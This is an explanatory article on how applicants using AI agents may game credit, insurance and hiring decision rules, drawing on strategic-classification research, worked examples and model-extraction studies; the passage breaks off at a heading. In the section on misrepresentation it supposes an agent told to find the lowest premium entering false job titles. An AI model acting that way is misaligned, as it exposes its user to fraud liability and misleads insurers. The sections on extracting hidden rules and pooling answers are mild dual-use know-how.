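# How lending, insurance and hiring change when applicants use AI agents to game the decision rules

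## What changes when applicants send AI agents to study a decision rule?

Lenders, insurers and employers make decisions about large numbers of people they have never met. Most rely on a decision rule, a procedure that turns facts about an applicant into an offer, a price or a refusal. The rule is often a score with a cut-off. The facts it uses are called features, and they can include a card balance, a job title or a line in a CV. Applicants have long tried to find out what the rules reward and to adjust what they show, with help from brokers, advice websites and paid consultants. They can now also give the job to an AI agent, a program that works towards a goal over many steps on its own. For example, an agent can open a browser, fill in a form, check the result and try again.

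One applicant who sends an AI agent to study a decision rule gets a slightly better deal and changes nothing else. If millions do it, the features the rule relies on may lose their value as evidence, and lenders, insurers and employers will change their rules.

### What each institution wants to know

A lender can't observe in advance how likely an applicant is to repay, so it buys a credit report and a score calculated from it. Utilisation, the share of a credit limit that the borrower is using, is one of the more heavily weighted factors in most American scores. Card issuers usually report balances to the credit bureaus once a month, often when the statement closes. Suppose a woman with a $5,000 limit spends $4,000 every month and always pays in full. If she waits for the statement before paying, the bureau records utilisation of 80%. If she pays $3,600 two days before it closes, the bureau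 records 8%. Her income, habits and chance of default are the same in both cases, but her score may differ by enough to change the interest rate on a loan.

A motor insurer estimates what a driver's claims will cost over the coming year by asking about age, address, car, past accidents and, in some countries, including Britain, occupation. Many people can describe their work truthfully in more than one way. Someone who runs a school kitchen might enter "cook", "chef" or "catering manager", and a price comparison site may return a different premium for each. Trying all three and choosing the one with the lowest premium is a small case of probing, which means submitting inputs to a decision rule, or comparing its past outcomes, to learn how it works.

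An employer wants to know how well a candidate will do the job, and judges this from a CV. A hurried recruiter or screening software compares the CV with the job advertisement. A candidate who wrote "looked after the company's books" may rank below one who used the advertisement's phrase, "accounts payable and month-end reconciliation", even if both did the same work. An AI agent can rewrite the first candidate's CV in the advertisement's wording in seconds.

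All three rules work because the feature was correlated with the quality among earlier applicants, few of whom chose their features with the rule in mind. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, Podimata's March 2025 survey of the field, divides features into causal ones, which alter the underlying quality when the applicant alters them, and proxies, which do not. Studying more makes a student a better candidate for college, while moving to a school where the same marks earn a higher class rank only improves a proxy. Rules that rely on proxies can be exploited, and their main protection is manipulation cost, which is the money, time or risk it takes for an applicant to change a feature by a given amount.

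### Improvement, gaming, misrepresentation and correction

People who argue about "gaming the algorithm" often conflate four kinds of conduct. Improvement means changing a feature by changing the underlying quality. Gaming means changing the feature without changing the quality, and it is usually lawful as long as every statement is true. Misrepresentation also leaves the quality unchanged, but involves telling the institution something false. Correction means fixing an error that the institution or its data supplier made.

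| | Lender | Motor insurer | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Repays debt and keeps it low | Drives fewer miles | Learns the skill in the vacancy |
| Lawful gaming | Pays the card just before the reporting date | Enters the cheapest of several true job titles | Rewords real experience to match the vacancy |
| Misrepresentation | Overstates income | Names a parent as main driver of a teenager's car | Lists a job never held |
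| Correction | Disputes a stranger's debt on the credit file | Gets another driver's accident off the claims record | Fixes a date that the screening software misread |

Only improvement changes the quality, so the division between causal features and proxies puts the other three rows together, but their effects on the institution differ a great deal. Correction makes its decisions more accurate, misrepresentation makes them less accurate, and lawful gaming can do either. The woman who pays $3,600 early was always a safe borrower, and 8% is arguably a better measure of her risk than 80% was. Another cardholder might find the same $3,600 by taking out a new loan that has not yet reached the credit file. He also shows 8%, but he is a worse risk than before. The bookkeeper who adopts the advertisement's wording may only be making up for crude screening. The effect of lawful gaming therefore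 depends largely on who does it. The rule may even sort applicants better than it did if most of them are people it undervalued, but if everyone games it, the institution learns very little from the feature.

Misrepresentation carries a legal risk that truthful gaming does not. In the United States, knowingly lying on a bank loan application can be a federal crime, and a British insurer can refuse to pay a claim if the customer deliberately gave false answers. Agents make misrepresentation easier because entering a false job title takes them no more effort than entering a true one. An agent told only to find the lowest premium may try false titles too, unless its developer has designed it not to. The applicant is likely to be held responsible for the form even if the agent supplied the false answers.

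### When everyone adjusts

Suppose a lender gives utilisation a heavy weight. The applicants' best response, the choice that leaves them best off given what the lender does, is to pay early. The lender's best response to that is to cut the weight, and once the weight is small, applicants gain little by paying early. In an equilibrium, every party is making its best response to everyone else, so nobody has a reason to change what they are doing, but both sides can end up worse off than they began. Researchers call the study of such contests strategic classification, and they usually model it as a game in which the institution announces its rule and applicants then respond. Most of these models assume that applicants know the whole rule, although Podimata points out that real applicants seldom do.

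Some features withstand gaming better than others. In economics, a signal is something an applicant shows that is informative because better applicants can produce it with less effort or money. A well-argued cover letter might once have taken a strong candidate an hour and a weak one a weekend. When the difference is large enough, applicants of different quality show different things and the employer can tell them apart, which economists call separation. If an agent writes the letter for both in a minute, the result may be pooling, in which applicants of different quality look the same and get the same treatment.

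Pooling can shrink a market. For example, five people might want an optional insurance policy. Their expected claims are $200, $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 a year, and each will pay up to $50 more than their expected claims. An insurer that cannot tell them apart has to charge at least the average, $600, and at that price the two customers with the lowest expected claims leave. The average among the other three is $800, so the $600 customer leaves. The average then rises to $900 and the $800 customer leaves too, so the one remaining customer pays $1,000. In this process, called adverse-selection unravelling, low-risk customers leave because the pooled price is too high for them, and their departure raises the price for those who stay. In practice it may stop early, or never start, because people value the cover more than in this example or because the law obliges them to buy it.

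Disclosure unravelling ends with the insurer knowing everyone's expected claims. Suppose the same five people can prove their expected claims at no cost. The $200 customer does so and gets a lower price. The four who stayed silent now average $700, so the $400 customer also has good reason to disclose, then the $600 customer, and so on until the insurer assumes that anyone still silent is the worst risk. They all disclose voluntarily because the insurer treats silence as bad news.

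AI agents make it easy to polish anything that an institution cannot verify, which favours pooling. They also make it easy to hand over verified records, which works against pooling, so they could push a market in either direction. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra's AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* describes agents from Sierra, which builds them for businesses. These agents can ask an applicant for access to bank data, review the cash flow and continue the application in the same conversation. Plaid, which supplies the connection, had already worked with OpenAI in May 2026 to let some ChatGPT subscribers link their accounts and ask questions about them.

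### What an agent adds to a human adviser

Mortgage brokers, CV writers and credit counsellors already study decision rules for their clients. The most obvious difference with an AI agent is that each attempt costs less. No adviser who charges by the hour would test forty versions of a CV, but an agent can test the fortieth for about as little as the first. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in the United States on September 8, 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate on a person's behalf, and it is free for most of what people need. The two paid tiers cost $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). The saving may be larger in insurance than elsewhere. One commentator, Vullierme, argues in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Stock Shock* that AI is removing two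 frictions that long protected brokers: the complex personal details that buyers had to supply and the difficulty of comparing bespoke products.

Agents are also persistent. Most people look at their car insurance when it comes up for renewal and at their credit score when they need a loan, but an agent such as Muse keeps working after its user closes the app and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval. Some businesses already treat this as a threat. Axios reports that the restaurant booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

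Shared learning is harder to establish. A human adviser learns from a few hundred clients, whereas a developer with millions of users could in principle learn which inputs worked for all of them. Meta runs each person's Muse on a separate virtual machine that other people's agents cannot reach, so lessons do not pass directly from one Muse to another. But by default Meta can train its models on users' conversations unless they opt out, so lessons could spread through training. It is an open question whether lessons about a particular insurer's prices or a particular lender's cut-off spread this way.

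Applicants who use the same model may behave alike even if their agents don't share what they learn. People who show the same vacancy to the same model will probably get much more similar advice than people who go to different CV consultants, and their features will then move in the same direction at the same time. This is an inference from how the products work, not a measured result. An institution can treat scattered gaming as noise, but a common shift looks like a change in the whole population of applicants. Uniformity may also make the gaming easier to spot.

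Safeguards and privacy concerns limit how applicants use agents. Muse prompts its user for confirmation before it sends an email or buys anything, and a separate program called Sentinel must approve whatever it sends to the internet. Bisaha (2026), in *AI agents can save you money*, reports that getting the most out of agents means giving up more privacy to technology companies with a mixed record on user data. Applicants will differ in how much privacy they are willing to give up, just as they already differ in how well they understand the rules and how easily they can adapt.

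### Where adoption stood in late 2026

The clearest evidence of how institutions have received these agents comes from insurance, where companies began by putting their own software inside a chatbot. In February 2026 the online insurance agent Insurify launched what it called the first insurance app in OpenAI's directory (Insurance Journal, *Insurify Starts App With ChatGPT to Allow Consumers to Shop for Insurance*, 2026). Users could see tailored rates in ChatGPT but had to buy the policy on Insurify's site. Within weeks the insurer Plymouth Rock launched its own quoting plugin (Insurance Business, *Insurers race into ChatGPT while agent rules stay silent*). In August Insurify upgraded its plugin to give real-time, personalised quotes and advertised prices from several carriers (Insurify, 2026). In such arrangements the seller still decides which questions to ask and what to show.

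A personal agent such as Meta's Muse works for the customer, and Deloitte's *Rethinking insurance distribution* notes that agents can already interact with insurers' websites whether the insurers enable it or not. On September 23, two weeks after Muse's launch, the online insurance marketplace Insurify blocked it. Insurify said it did so because Muse showed users only the price and left out limits, deductibles, discounts, eligibility and disclosures (Hemenway, 2026, *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse*). It said the same standard applied to any agent, and offered to work with Meta on an integration that met it. Its complaint was about what buyers understood, not gaming. A marketplace also has a commercial interest in keeping shoppers on its own pages.

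Negotiated access then replaced the block. On October 9, Sierra published a draft of a Personal Agent Protocol, known as Poppy, and announced 35 additional design partners. The same day, Insurify said it was joining Sierra and other technology companies to shape AI-powered insurance shopping. By December 3, PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) reported that Insurify and another marketplace, The Zebra, had opened to personal agents, which could compare quotes and shop for cover there. A third company, Buddy, let agents in early access obtain a quote, bind the policy (put the cover into force) and pay. The insurer Lemonade was preparing native support. Access came with conditions, but agents can also use a channel that returns real quotes to probe the decision rule, unless the marketplace limits how many variants of one customer an agent may submit.

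Figures on AI use are large but only loosely related to whether applicants use agents to study decision rules. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and OpenAI says that over 200 million people a month ask it about personal finance. *Investors Are Betting on Agents That Shop for You* (Renbarger, 2026) cites an Adobe survey in which 41% of respondents had used AI for online shopping, which covers far more than delegating a purchase. Renbarger judged in September that most of the activity was still in building infrastructure for the day when agents can be trusted with a credit card. PYMNTS found that 49% of interested consumers would let an AI assistant handle both routine and large purchases, but that figure excludes consumers who were not interested. None of these figures measures how many loan, insurance or job applications agents prepared, or how often they tried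 several versions first.

Nobody has yet observed an equilibrium in which millions of applicants use capable agents and institutions have finished adjusting to them. Muse is three months old, and the insurance marketplaces have only just opened. We can only infer what such an equilibrium would look like from theory and from partial cases, such as job applications written with language models, the older trade in credit repair, and credit report disputes now drafted by AI tools.

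## How should an institution decide when applicants can change what it sees?

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the game that most of the theory starts from, and explained it with an example about books. Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school, so a selective school might want to count the books in each applicant's home. But books are cheap, so parents who know the rule can buy many that nobody reads.

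The game has three steps:

1. The institution publishes a decision rule f, which gives 1 (accept) or 0 (reject) for any set of features.
2. An applicant whose true features are x chooses which features x′ to show. She picks the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′), where c(x, x′) is the manipulation cost of getting from x to x′.
3. The institution applies f to x′. Its decision is correct if it matches what the applicant merited on her true features x.

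Acceptance is worth 1 here, so an applicant changes her features only if the rule would otherwise reject her and some accepted x′ has a c below 1. She then moves to the one with the lowest c. An institution that knows c can work out everyone's response in advance and publish the f that will be most accurate once applicants have responded. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds.

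How hard it is to find the best decision rule depends on what it costs applicants to change their features. Hardt and colleagues proved that a fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy if these costs are separable. Roughly, this means that each set of features has its own cost, and an applicant bears the difference between the cost of the set she shows and the cost of the set she started with. For costs in general, they proved that even a close approximation to the best rule is NP-hard to find, so no fast method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Separability is a strong assumption because, as *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) points out, it makes the move between any two sets of features free in at least one direction. If one borrower has a low card balance and a short credit history, and another has a high balance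 and a long history, neither can acquire the other's record for free.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender sees a single score between 0 and 1. Applicants' true quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those with x of at least 0.5 are qualified. If nobody games the score, it equals x, and a cut-off of 0.5 accepts every qualified applicant and no one else. Now suppose applicants can raise their scores at a cost of c per unit, up to the maximum of 1. Acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant, so nobody will pay for a rise of more than 1/c.

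At c = 4, an applicant can raise their score by at most 0.25. If the lender leaves the cut-off at 0.5, everyone above 0.25 gets in, and a third of those accepted are unqualified. If it moves the cut-off to 0.75, only applicants who start at 0.5 or above can reach it, so the lender accepts exactly the people it wanted. In general, the best cut-off is 0.5 + 1/c.

Applicants between 0.5 and 0.75 now have to spend 4 × (0.75 − x) each, which comes to 0.125 per head of the population. The total was the same when the cut-off was 0.5, but it came from unqualified applicants between 0.25 and 0.5. By raising the cut-off, the lender has moved the whole cost onto people it would have accepted without their spending anything if gaming were impossible.

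The formula works only while the cut-off stays on the scale, which requires c to be at least 2.

| Cost per unit (c) | Best cut-off | Lowest quality accepted | Unqualified share of those accepted | Spending by qualified applicants, per head of population | Spending by unqualified applicants, per head of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.25 | 0 |
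| 1.25 | 1 | 0.2 | 37.5% | 0.156 | 0.244 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Cheaper gaming at first makes qualified applicants spend more. When c falls from 4 to 2, each unit costs half as much, but the lender moves the cut-off twice as far above 0.5 and total spending doubles. Below 2, the lender can't raise the cut-off any further because it is already at the top of the scale. At 1.25, that cut-off lets in everyone above 0.2. At 1, everyone can afford a perfect score and the result is pooling. Real scores also have limits, since a borrower can't show utilisation below zero and a CV can't match more than all of the phrases in an advertisement.

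Instead of raising the cut-off, a lender could pass borderline cases to a person. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, analyse this with a one-dimensional score much like the one above. The institution keeps its original cut-off but abstains within a band around it, and each abstention has a cost. Applicants must score above the band to be accepted automatically, which deters unqualified ones when gaming is fairly expensive. They prove that the option never leaves the institution worse off, since it can always choose not to abstain. How much it benefits depends on the cost of a review. In their example, if a review costs less than half as much as a wrong decision and the score scale is long enough, the best band is wide enough to keep every unqualified applicant from being accepted automatically.

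### Who pays for accuracy

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a rule as the least that a qualified applicant must spend to be accepted, averaged over all qualified applicants. At c = 4 and a cut-off of 0.75, it is 0.25. This is twice the figure per head of population, because only half the population is qualified. They prove that the social burden must rise if an institution replaces the rule it would have used without gaming with one that is more accurate under gaming. The proof assumes that it costs applicants more to reach features associated with better outcomes, and nothing to move to features associated with worse ones.

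The trade-off can be steep. In the worked example, with c = 4, a cut-off of 0.5 imposes no burden, but the lender gets 25% of its decisions wrong. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 lowers the error rate to 10% and raises the burden to 0.09. Eliminating the remaining errors raises the burden to 0.25. Milli and colleagues criticise earlier research for considering only the two ends of this range, and argue that the right choice usually lies between them.

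They also give a reason to prefer a milder equilibrium, in which the institution doesn't commit to a cut-off in advance and makes its best response to the scores it receives. In the example, any cut-off between 0.625 and 0.75 is then stable. At 0.625, the applicants who raise their scores to reach the cut-off start between 0.375 and 0.625, and half of them are qualified, so the lender is just willing to accept them. The burden falls to 0.0625, a quarter of what it is at 0.75, but 12.5% of all applicants are accepted without being qualified.

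Guarding against gaming can also burden some groups more than others. Milli and colleagues studied 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They counted a borrower as defaulting if they went at least 90 days without paying a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. Among borrowers who repaid, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. If a lender raises its cut-off to guard against gaming, creditworthy black borrowers therefore tend to have to raise their scores by more, and the gap in burden between the groups widens as the cut-off rises. The researchers used real scores and defaults but made a simple assumption about how hard it is to gain each point instead of measuring it, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

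### When some applicants can game more cheaply

The lender in the worked example could sort applicants perfectly because they all faced the same cost. Now suppose that half of its applicants have a capable agent and face a cost of 2 per unit, the other half face a cost of 4, and the lender can't tell the two groups apart.

A cut-off of 0.75 is right for applicants without agents, but it admits every agent user with quality above 0.25. A cut-off of 1 is right for agent users, but it rejects half of the qualified applicants without agents. At 0.875 the lender makes both mistakes, each half as often. It misjudges 12.5% of all applicants in all three cases, so moving the cut-off changes who benefits and who suffers from the errors without reducing their number.

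Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, showed that this pattern is general. If gaming is easier for one group and the institution must apply the same rule to everyone, any rule worth considering makes mistakes that favor that group. It accepts some unqualified people from that group, rejects some qualified people from the other, or does both. They proved this for a single feature with almost any costs that rise with how far an applicant shifts it, and for several features with linear costs. The result can hold even when both groups pay the same price. A $100 course is a bigger sacrifice for a poor applicant than for a rich one, and in the model this has the same effect as a higher price.

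Hu and colleagues found that subsidizing the disadvantaged group's costs can leave everyone except the institution worse off. In their example, the two groups are of equal size, and applicants are qualified if their feature value is at least 0.4 in the advantaged group or 0.3 in the disadvantaged group. Without a subsidy, the institution sets its cut-off at about 0.398, which classifies everyone in the disadvantaged group correctly but admits some unqualified members of the advantaged group. If it can offer a subsidy, the institution does best to pay about 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raise the cut-off to 0.546. It then rejects qualified members of the disadvantaged group with features between 0.3 and 0.348. Those who still get in spend more than before, even with the subsidy, because the cut-off is so much higher. The advantaged group also spends more, and its unqualified members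 are no longer admitted.

Hu and colleagues note that subsidies don't always backfire, and that an institution can prevent the harm by promising to classify people as it did before. They also show that in some cases the institution and both groups would prefer that nobody could game the rules. An employer or public agency that gave poorer applicants free AI agents would be offering such a subsidy, and whether it helped them would depend on what then happened to the cut-off.

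### Rules that reward improvement

Subsidies look better if they pay for improvement. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models a subsidy that lowers the cost of recourse but not the cost of manipulation. Recourse here means a real change that would get a rejected applicant accepted. Once the subsidy is large enough, increasing it narrows the gap between groups in how many people choose recourse. Under some assumptions about costs, the institution also gains.

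An institution may be able to encourage improvement without paying for it, by choosing what to reward. Kleinberg and Raghavan asked when this is possible in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort between actions that raise one or more features, and the evaluator sees only the features. Their main example is a teacher deciding how much weight to give homework and exams, but the model also applies to hiring.

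Suppose an employer scores candidates on a CV and a work sample. An hour learning the job adds 2 points to each score. An hour polishing the CV adds 3 points to the CV score alone, and an hour memorising leaked answers adds 3 to the work sample score alone. If only the CV counts, candidates will polish it. If the employer averages the two scores, an hour of learning raises the average by 2 points and an hour of either kind of gaming raises it by 1.5, so candidates will learn the job.

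Now suppose that AI agents make gaming more productive, so that each hour of it adds 5 points. A candidate who spends half an hour on each kind of gaming gains 2.5 points on both scores, more than an hour of learning would add to either. No choice of weights can make learning the better option, and neither can any other rule that rewards higher scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. Without it, the evaluator can induce the effort it wants using just a weighted sum of the features.

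The employer in this example knows which actions make someone better at the job, but in practice this is often hard to find out. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, consider a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but if good engineers simply enjoy contributing, it produces more contributions and no more skill. The company's past data may look the same in both cases. Miller and colleagues proved that designing a rule that induces improvement is at least as hard as discovering which features cause which, so a lender or employer can't avoid the causal question by using a cleverer algorithm.

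Removing every non-causal feature from the rule isn't enough to make applicants improve, and it isn't always necessary. In one of the paper's examples, the rule rewards only a non-causal feature, but applicants improve because changing that feature together with a causal one is easier than changing it alone. A certificate might work like this if the easiest way to pass the exam were to learn the subject. If an AI agent could take the exam for the applicant, the same certificate would reward gaming.

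Causal features have a further advantage when applicants are willing to put a lot of effort into qualifying. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, give conditions under which a rule that uses only causal features makes no errors once applicants have responded. Suppose that everyone who earns at least $50,000 repays, nobody who earns under $30,000 does, and in between it depends on things the lender can't see, such as help from family. A cut-off at $50,000 turns away some people in the middle who would have repaid. But if everyone in the middle can raise their income to $50,000, they will all do so, and they will all repay. Anyone who raises their income to $50,000 from below $30,000 also becomes a good borrower, so extra effort by applicants does no harm. In the earlier example, where only the score changed,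 extra effort stopped the rule from sorting applicants.

The conditions are demanding because the uncertain range must be limited and everyone in it must be able and willing to leave it. When the conditions fail, a lender that ignores non-causal features may lose more by giving up useful information than it gains in protection against gaming. Góis and colleagues also find that applicants can be better off with a lender that anticipates their responses, when their welfare includes the long-term harm of taking on a loan they can't repay. Milli and colleagues were more pessimistic because in their model nothing an applicant does affects repayment. The 2026 results come from proofs and experiments on synthetic data, so they show only what could happen in a loan market.

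The income example also has a practical problem. The theorem is about income itself, but the lender sees a figure on a form or a payslip. If an applicant can change that figure without changing their income, the lender is again relying on a proxy rather than a causal feature. This seems to me the main obstacle to applying the result, because AI agents are much better at filling in forms than at raising people's incomes.

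### A field test in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight describe what they believe was the first field experiment on a scoring rule designed to withstand gaming. They recruited 1,557 people in Kenya, who installed an app that recorded their phone use and paid them rewards. The app imitated digital lenders that score borrowers on phone use. Those lenders' customers have learned which habits raise their credit limits.

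The online appendix to the latest version of the study, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), describes how the app gave every participant a randomly chosen challenge each week. In control weeks it paid 50 shillings for accepting the challenge and asked for no change in behaviour. In other weeks it paid for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening. The researchers varied the rates at random, which let them estimate the cost of changing each behaviour. Texts were the easiest to change. The estimated cost coefficient was about 14 times as high for making a call as for sending a text, and receiving calls was harder to manipulate than making them.

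In the final phase, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants faced an ordinary scoring rule and others faced one designed to account for manipulation. Separately, some knew only which characteristic the app was predicting, while others saw the formula in plain language and could use sliders to test how changing their behaviour would affect their payment.

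To build the manipulation-aware rule, the lender assumes that people change a behaviour in proportion to the weight on it, divided by how hard it is to change. The lender then chooses the weights that will predict best after people have responded, so the rule relies less on features that are easy to fake. If everyone shifted a feature by the same amount, the lender could subtract the shift. The harm comes from people shifting it by different amounts, as in the example with two levels of difficulty, and the model allows for some people being better at gaming than others.

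In the 2020 results, revealing the formula reduced the predictive performance of ordinary rules by 23% on average and that of manipulation-aware rules by about 8%. The 2026 appendix suggests that the benefit of manipulation-aware rules depends heavily on what the rule predicts. According to the researchers' fitted model, disclosure would raise the typical error in predicting income from $3.57 to $3.88 for an ordinary rule, but only from $3.58 to $3.59 for a manipulation-aware one. For scores on an intelligence test, disclosure would add less than two cents to the error of either rule.

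A lender may be able to get most of this benefit without an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues also asked people how they would respond to hypothetical rewards. The answers badly understated the differences in cost, implying that a call costs only about 1.4 times as much as a text. But a rule based on those answers still had a predicted error of $3.64 for income once the rule was disclosed, about four-fifths of the improvement.

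This is the best evidence that anticipating manipulation can work outside a model, but the experiment was quite different from a loan market. Nobody borrowed or repaid anything, the weekly stakes were small, and participants changed their behaviour by hand. An agent that could send texts on its owner's behalf would make some of these features much easier to change, and the lender would have to estimate again how hard each one is to manipulate.

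### Where the assumptions fail

Misjudging applicants' costs can lead to many wrong decisions. If the lender in the worked example believes that c is 4 when agents have cut it to 2, it will set the cut-off at 0.75, and a third of the people it accepts will be unqualified. If it believes that c is 2 when it is still 4, it will set the cut-off at 1 and reject half of its qualified applicants. Small errors may do less harm. On data about spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when they deliberately got the costs or the amount of gaming somewhat wrong.

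Applicants' costs also depend on the institution's own decisions. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) gives the example of American colleges that stopped requiring admissions tests during the pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In simulations partly based on admissions data, a college that allowed for such shifts accepted some extra errors in the first year in return for less gaming in the second. The worked example also requires larger changes to cost applicants more, which may not hold with AI agents, because someone who already pays a flat monthly fee for an agent may pay almost nothing extra for a larger change.

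Podimata notes that there is no standard model yet for applicants who know only part of the rule. Some recent work, including *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025), lets applicants be mistaken about both the rule and what causes what. An applicant who misunderstands the causal links may put effort into the wrong thing even when the rule is well designed. In the Kenyan experiment, the ordinary rules did much worse once people could see the formula, which gives a rough idea of how much knowledge matters. How well agents can work out a formula they haven't been shown is a separate question.

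The institution also has to stick to the rule it chooses. Suppose lenders agree to put little weight on a feature that is easy to game. Applicants then have little reason to game it, so it becomes informative again, and any one lender can gain by giving it more weight. Frankel and Kartik argue in *Improving Information* that a search engine or a government programme may be able to resist this temptation. In competitive markets such as lending, they argue, decisions tend to settle on whatever looks best given the data, which puts more weight on manipulable features than is good for accuracy.

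Not everyone who could gain from gaming a rule will do it. Milli and colleagues doubt that people respond optimally, and suggest that an institution might raise its cut-off gradually as knowledge of the rule spreads. They mention romance novelists who traded tips in private chat groups for gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

In the worked example, the best cut-off depends sharply on the share of applicants who use agents. Suppose that c is 4 and that applicants without agents never game. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 towards 0.75 keeps out more unqualified applicants who use agents, but it also rejects more qualified applicants who don't. If 40% use agents, the lender does best to leave the cut-off at 0.5 and wrongly accept the unqualified applicants who game, who make up about 10% of all applicants. If 60% use them, it does best to raise the cut-off to 0.75. It is still wrong about 10%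 of applicants, but they are now qualified people who didn't game. The best cut-off jumps from 0.5 to 0.75 when the share using agents passes exactly half. The change is this abrupt because quality is spread evenly and both kinds of error count equally. A real lender would probably raise its cut-off more gradually, but the applicants harmed by the increase would still be qualified people who had not started using agents.

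## Can applicants learn a hidden rule, and does secrecy protect it?

Most of the models described so far assume that applicants know the decision rule, but few lenders or insurers publish theirs. FICO, the best-known American credit-scoring company, tells the public roughly which kinds of information count but keeps the exact formula secret. Institutions still have to answer applicants, though, and their answers reveal something about the rule. A quote or pre-approval shows how the rule treats one set of features, and the outcomes of past applicants, if someone collects them, show how it treated many. Lenders in some countries must also give reasons for a refusal, and a lender may suggest a change that would have reversed it.

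### How many answers it takes

Suppose a lender multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant. A borrower with 50% utilisation and four years of credit history scores 620. She would score 640 if only her utilisation changed, to 40%, and 625 if she only gained a fifth year of history. Each percentage point of utilisation therefore lowers the score by 2 points, each year of history raises it by 5, and the constant must be 700. Three exact scores are enough to work out this rule with two features. In general, a rule with d features has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 exact scores are enough if the profiles differ sufficiently. The same number is enough for a logistic score, which turns the weighted sum into a probability, because anyone who sees the probability can convert it back.

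Yes-or-no answers reveal less than exact scores. Someone who knows one accepted profile and one refused profile can test the point halfway between them, then halve the remaining gap, and so on. Ten tests locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original gap. Learning a rule with 20 features takes 20 such boundary points, or about 200 answers, compared with 21 exact scores.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) traces this research to Lowd and Meek, who showed in 2005 that an attacker needs only a modest number of extra yes-or-no questions to gain precision. In 2016 Tramèr and co-authors extended the attacks to logistic regression, neural networks and decision trees. They studied commercial prediction services that returned a confidence value with each answer, which is much more useful to an attacker than a yes or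 no alone.

Later work looked at suggested changes, which researchers call counterfactual explanations. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used a small number of these explanations to build faithful copies of models. Otto and colleagues have now proved that one can be enough to copy a linear rule. If the lender suggests the smallest change in straight-line distance, that change is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so a feature that moves twice as far as another has twice the weight. The end point of the change lies on the boundary, which gives the cut-off.

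A lender can reveal less of its rule by measuring the size of a change as the sum of the changes to each feature. The smallest change then usually alters only one feature, and an attacker may need d + 1 suggestions to learn the rule. If the lender also builds in a safety margin, so that an applicant who falls slightly short of the suggested change still passes, the attacker may also need up to d + 1 ordinary answers.

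These proofs assume a linear rule and an attacker who can submit any profile. An applicant can try several job titles on an insurance form, but she can't add ten years to her credit history when the lender gets it from a bureau. Real rules may also be more complicated, and so harder to copy, although Otto and colleagues note that banking regulation favours simple models because they are easier to explain.

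### Pooling answers across applicants

Limiting quotes per person slows one applicant but does little against a group. If a lender allows each person three quotes and gives exact scores, seven people who share their scores have the 21 readings needed to work out a rule with 20 features. If it gives only yes-or-no answers, 67 people can share about 200 answers. None of them has exceeded the limit or looks unusual. They also differ in features that no individual could vary, such as the length of their credit history. A developer that let its agents share answers could collect far more. The lender could give everyone less informative answers, such as rounded prices, but honest customers would then find it harder to compare offers.

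Pooled outcomes are useful even if nobody applied in order to test the rule. Suppose a lender refused someone with 30% credit utilisation and two years of credit history, and accepted someone with 40% and six years. If the rule is linear, Otto and colleagues' results imply that the lender must also accept someone with 50% and ten years. The change from the first profile to the second raised the score past the cut-off, so making the same change again raises it further. An agent can work this out without knowing the rule's weights.

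In 2018 two German campaign groups, AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation Deutschland, asked people to request their own credit reports from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau, and donate them to OpenSCHUFA, a project that pooled the reports. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) cites OpenSCHUFA as an attempt to reverse-engineer a secret algorithm. The project didn't recover the scoring formula. Journalists who analysed the donated reports found oddities, including poor scores for people with no recorded payment problems. But the donors were volunteers, and their reports didn't include everything that went into the score.

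Applicants can game a rule without learning all of it. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes how credit repair companies exploited one feature of American credit scores. They charged clients to be added, in name only, as users of a stranger's well-managed credit card account.

### Reasons that the law requires

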